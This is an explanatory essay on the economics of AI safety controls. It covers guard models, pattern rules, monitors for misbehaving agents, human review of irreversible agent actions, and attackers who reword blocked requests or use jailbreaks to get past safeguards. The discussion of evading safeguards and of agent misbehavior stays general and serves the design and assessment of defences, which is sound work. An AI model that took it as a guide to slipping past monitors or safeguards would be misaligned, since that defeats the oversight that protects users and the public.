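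Testing controls separately does not measure s, which can be small. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.5% of unsafe questions by itself and 6.0% when Llama Guard checked its answers, so the guard stopped a fifth of the model's misses. With Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 28% to 25.5%, so the guard stopped less than a tenth of the misses. The drop for Llama 3.1 8B was only three or four questions, so chance may explain it.

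The value of a control also depends on which other controls the company already has. When Yang counted referrals to a person as catches, the pattern rules stopped 22 dangerous actions that one group of three judges had missed. They stopped only 3 of the 5 actions missed by each of the other groups, which included GPT-5.5. A company should therefore measure s again whenever it changes its other controls.

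### An illustrative budget

Suppose a company receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its model answers 20 of the harmful ones. The company can buy control A or control B.

| | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all harmful requests missed when used alone | 15% | 30% |
| Share missed among the 20 that the model answers | 60% | 30% |
| Extra harmful requests stopped | 8 | 14 |
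| Computing and delay | $400 | $50 |
| Extra legitimate requests blocked, at $1 each | $600 | $500 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $550 |
| Break-even harm per case | $125 | $39 |

Control A is more accurate on its own, but the model would have refused most of the requests A catches even without it. If each harmful answer costs $100, A prevents $800 of harm for $1,000, while B prevents $1,400 of harm for $550.

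After buying B, the company has 6 misses left. If A still catches 40% of them, it stops 2.4 more and breaks even at about $417 per case. At best A would catch all 6, with a break-even of $167, and at worst it would catch none. The same calculation can show that an existing control is no longer worth keeping because the others now catch nearly everything it does.

A real company would need more than 20 misses to measure s. If A stops 8 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, and B's from 46% to 88%. With 200 misses and the same proportions, the ranges would narrow to about 33–47% and 64–76%, which is enough to tell the controls apart.

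### When the ranking changes

Control B stops more requests and costs less than A, so it is the better choice however harmful each case is. With 10 harmful requests per million instead of 100, the break-even harms rise to $1,250 and $393, but the base rate doesn't change this ranking.

The ranking can change if A's misses overlap less with the model's.

| Share of the model's misses that A also misses | Extra requests A stops | A's break-even harm | A is better than B if each case costs more than |
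|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (no correlation) | 17 | $59 | $150 |
| 20% | 16 | $63 | $225 |
| 25% | 15 | $67 | $450 |
| 30% | 14 | $71 | Never |
| 60% | 8 | $125 | Never |

If A's misses are uncorrelated with the model's, A stops three more requests than B for an extra $450, so it is the better choice when harm per case exceeds $150. The base rate also matters. The next table assumes no correlation and harm of $500 per case.

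| Harmful requests per million | Net value of A | Net value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7,500 | $6,450 | A |
| 10 | −$150 | $150 | B |
| 5 | −$575 | −$200 | Neither |

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a similar switch in a cost calculation for AI-written customer-service drafts. Each missed error costs $50, and each false alarm costs $0.42 of a senior employee's time. When 2% of drafts contain errors, the cheapest choice is a single monitor that reads the model's internal features. At 20%, it is cheaper to add a simpler monitor and review a draft if either one flags it. The paper also reports that using both monitors is the better choice when missed errors are cheap relative to false alarms. This looks reversed, because flagging more drafts makes more sense when missed errors are expensive.

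### Estimating the harm from one case

Most harmful answers lead to no damage, so h averages many harmless outcomes with a few expensive ones. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million paid by Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $15 million paid by the casino company Caesars in 2023. If one harmful answer in 100,000 led to a ransom like Colonial Pipeline's, h would be $44, enough to justify B but not A. The true figure would be higher, because victims also lose business and pay for lawyers and repairs.

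Computer security has a well-known ceiling for such spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that, in a model published in 2002, the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, for two broad kinds of relationship between spending and risk. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this ceiling to controls on AI agents.

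The ceiling is stricter than the marginal-value rule. B meets it only if each of the 20 misses costs at least $75, compared with $39 under the rule. The 2002 model assumes that a company can buy protection in any amount and that each extra dollar buys less. But B is a single product that a company can't buy in part. A budget above 37% of the expected loss is therefore a reason to check the estimates, but not to reject a control that measurably pays for itself.

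### Five deployments compared

| Deployment | Where controls can go | What to measure before buying |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an interface | Everywhere, including the weights and activations | Share of the current system's misses that the control stops, and the time attackers need to get past it |
| Downloadable weights | Training data and trained behavior; whoever runs the model decides on the rest | Effort needed to remove the restriction, and what rival models already offer |
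| Voice assistant with a tight delay limit | Fast checks beside the model, and checks on later sentences while earlier ones play | Delay on the slowest 1% of requests, using the real hardware |
| Agent that can take irreversible actions | Limits on tools, checks before actions, and human approval | Share of harmful actions caught in time, and false alarms per task |
| Small business using another company's model | Checks on requests, answers and tools, plus the provider's settings | What the provider already stops, and false positives on the business's own traffic |

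The developer of a closed model can spread the cost of testing over many requests. A $100,000 test adds $100 per million requests if the developer receives a billion requests, but more than $8,000 per million if the maker of the coding assistant runs it and receives 12 million a year. Large developers therefore have the least excuse for not testing whether their controls work. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

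A restriction on downloadable weights can be worthwhile even if experts can remove it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models such restrictions as deterring casual misuse, having no effect on sophisticated attackers, and causing legitimate users some inconvenience. For example, if 15 of the 20 people who would misuse a model are casual users, a restriction that deters 60% of those 15 stops 9 people. Developers should measure the deterrence and the inconvenience separately.

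The benefit also shrinks as other models catch up. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and about 15% still lack one after two years. Sytsma (2026) similarly argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the falling cost of copying a capability steadily increases the number of people with a reason to acquire it. A developer should therefore count only the harm that a restriction prevents before attackers find a substitute.

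A voice assistant's strict delay limit rules out some controls before the company compares costs. If a check may add at most 100 milliseconds, for example, the fastest version of the input check Reflex-Guard would sometimes be too slow running before the model. It would nearly always fit the limit running at the same time as a model that takes 200 milliseconds to start answering.

Speech also leaves time for output checks. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say, while a model that writes 50 tokens a second generates it in about 0.4 seconds. The assistant can check the second sentence while the user hears the first. Only the check on the opening words adds delay, so the company could rely on a fast input check or a probe until the first full check finishes.

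**Agent with irreversible actions.** A check on an agent is useful only if it works in time. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines an agent's situation as safe if some course of action can still avoid failure from then on. If control B detects 14 harmful actions, but 6 of them only after failure has become unavoidable, it prevents at most 8. Backups help by making more actions reversible.

The company also has to handle false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for misbehaving agents on a set of cases, 8.1% of which involved misbehavior. A language-model judge was correct in 60% of its alerts. A pattern-based guard flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only 9% of its alerts were correct. Where misbehavior is rarer, a much smaller share of the judge's alerts would be correct.

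Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for deciding how many actions a person should review. If the agent takes a share a of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

r · (1 − a) + h · a · (1 + β · a)

where r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much unreviewed errors compound. With a $1 review and β at 1.5, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed if h is $0.30, 8% if it is $0.80, and none if it is $1 or more. Deleting a customer's database would usually justify a review, while reading a file would not. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or β for a working agent.

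A small business using another company's model should start by limiting its own tools, since those limits don't depend on recognizing an attack. For the coding assistant, that could mean letting the scanner test only websites the user has proved they own.

Rented filters still need testing on the business's own traffic, because they can do badly on specialized text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged an average of 15.4% of harmless texts about American brokerage rules. Another product, LLM Guard, flagged none of them, but that result doesn't show whether it catches harmful texts.

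The most accurate judge may be poor value. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 was best at applying written policies, but several much cheaper models were nearly as good.

### Attackers who respond to the controls

The marginal-value rule treats the number of attacks as fixed and counts each blocked request as prevented harm. But if an attacker rewords a blocked request and succeeds five minutes later, the block has only delayed the harm.

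In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure how much time safeguards add to an attacker's project. They estimate how many people attempt a harmful project, how long they are willing to work on it, and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Suppose 100 people try to build a weapon, and everyone who works long enough succeeds. With an unprotected AI model, the project takes ten weeks, and half of them would work that long. If evading the safeguards adds ten weeks, and only a tenth would work for twenty, successes fall from 50 to 10. The safeguards prevent 40 successes even if everyone who persists eventually gets every answer from the model.

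For slow projects of this kind, the time a control adds is a better measure than the number of requests it blocks. Clymer and colleagues also use added time to decide how quickly a developer must respond to a new jailbreak. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit after all the safeguards failed, so a one-month deadline for responding was short enough. They call the simulation model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and it is hard to apply to harm that takes only a few requests.

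Attackers may also give up if success is not worth the effort. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a defender who chooses how quickly to find flaws and how quickly to repair them after an attack. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. If D is the rate of discovery and R the rate of repair, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw first is

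1 − √(D · R / θ)

until D · R reaches θ, when searching no longer pays. The threshold θ is higher when a flaw is more valuable to the attacker or easier to find, and lower when searching is more expensive.

Suppose θ is 100 and both rates are 5 per month. The attacker succeeds half the time, and each success lasts a fifth of a month on average, so the expected time under attack is 0.10 months. Doubling the repair rate cuts the chance of success to 29% and the expected time to 0.03 months. A calculation that ignored the attacker's response would give 0.05 months and undervalue the faster repairs.

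Depending on prices, the defender in this model does best by buying no extra protection, buying some and accepting that attacks will continue, or buying just enough to deter them. Once attacks are deterred, more protection has no value. This result depends on the attacker knowing the defenses and weighing costs sensibly, which fits a criminal business better than someone acting out of anger.

### Harm that falls on other people

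Companies rarely pay for all the harm they cause, so a company that applies the rule only to its own losses will buy too little protection. Commey models this with the share of harm that a developer takes into account. If that share is 30%, control B is worth buying for the company only when each case does at least $131 of total harm, instead of $39.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses its use of AI and its security spending together. The chance of a breach is α / (α + d), where α is the amount of AI the firm uses and d is its security spending. If a breach costs the firm $1 per unit of AI, the first dollar of security saves at most a dollar, so it is rational for the firm to spend nothing. If outsiders lose another $3 per unit, the firm still has no reason to spend, but the total cost to the firm and outsiders is lowest when security spending equals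 α, which halves the chance of a breach. The amounts are not realistic, because the model makes a breach certain without security spending.

A company that wants to count this harm should calculate each control's value twice, once with its own expected losses and once with everyone's. Liability or regulation would have to make it buy the controls that are worth their cost only in the second calculation.

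### Catastrophes with unknown probabilities

For a catastrophe, nobody can estimate h or the chance of a miss from past cases. A company can instead calculate how likely the catastrophe must be for a control to pay for itself. If a control costs $1 million a year and halves the risk of a $10 billion disaster, it breaks even when the yearly probability of the disaster without the control is one in 5,000. An October 2025 report from the research organization RAND similarly considers what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

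Experts may disagree about whether the risk is above or below that line. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the yearly probability is one in 100 and a 90% chance that it is one in a million. The average is about one in 1,000, so the control is worth buying, even though the company thinks the risk is probably negligible. Nearly all of the average comes from the pessimistic estimate, so changing that estimate could reverse the decision.

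Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, makes a similar argument for whole countries. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person at the value of life Jones uses. In most of the paper's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones added that the risk does not have to be likely to justify large measures.

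The strongest objection is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any expense, including controls that do nothing. Jones makes the amount worth spending depend on how effective the spending is, which a company can test. A classifier that stops nothing that the current system misses has no value against a catastrophe, however severe.

Clymer and colleagues propose setting a limit on risk first, before considering costs. The developer does not release the model if its estimated risk is above the limit, and restricts access if the risk later approaches the limit. The developer can then use the marginal-value rule to find the cheapest set of controls that keeps the risk below the limit. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a developer that bears only part of the harm has a reason to set it too high.
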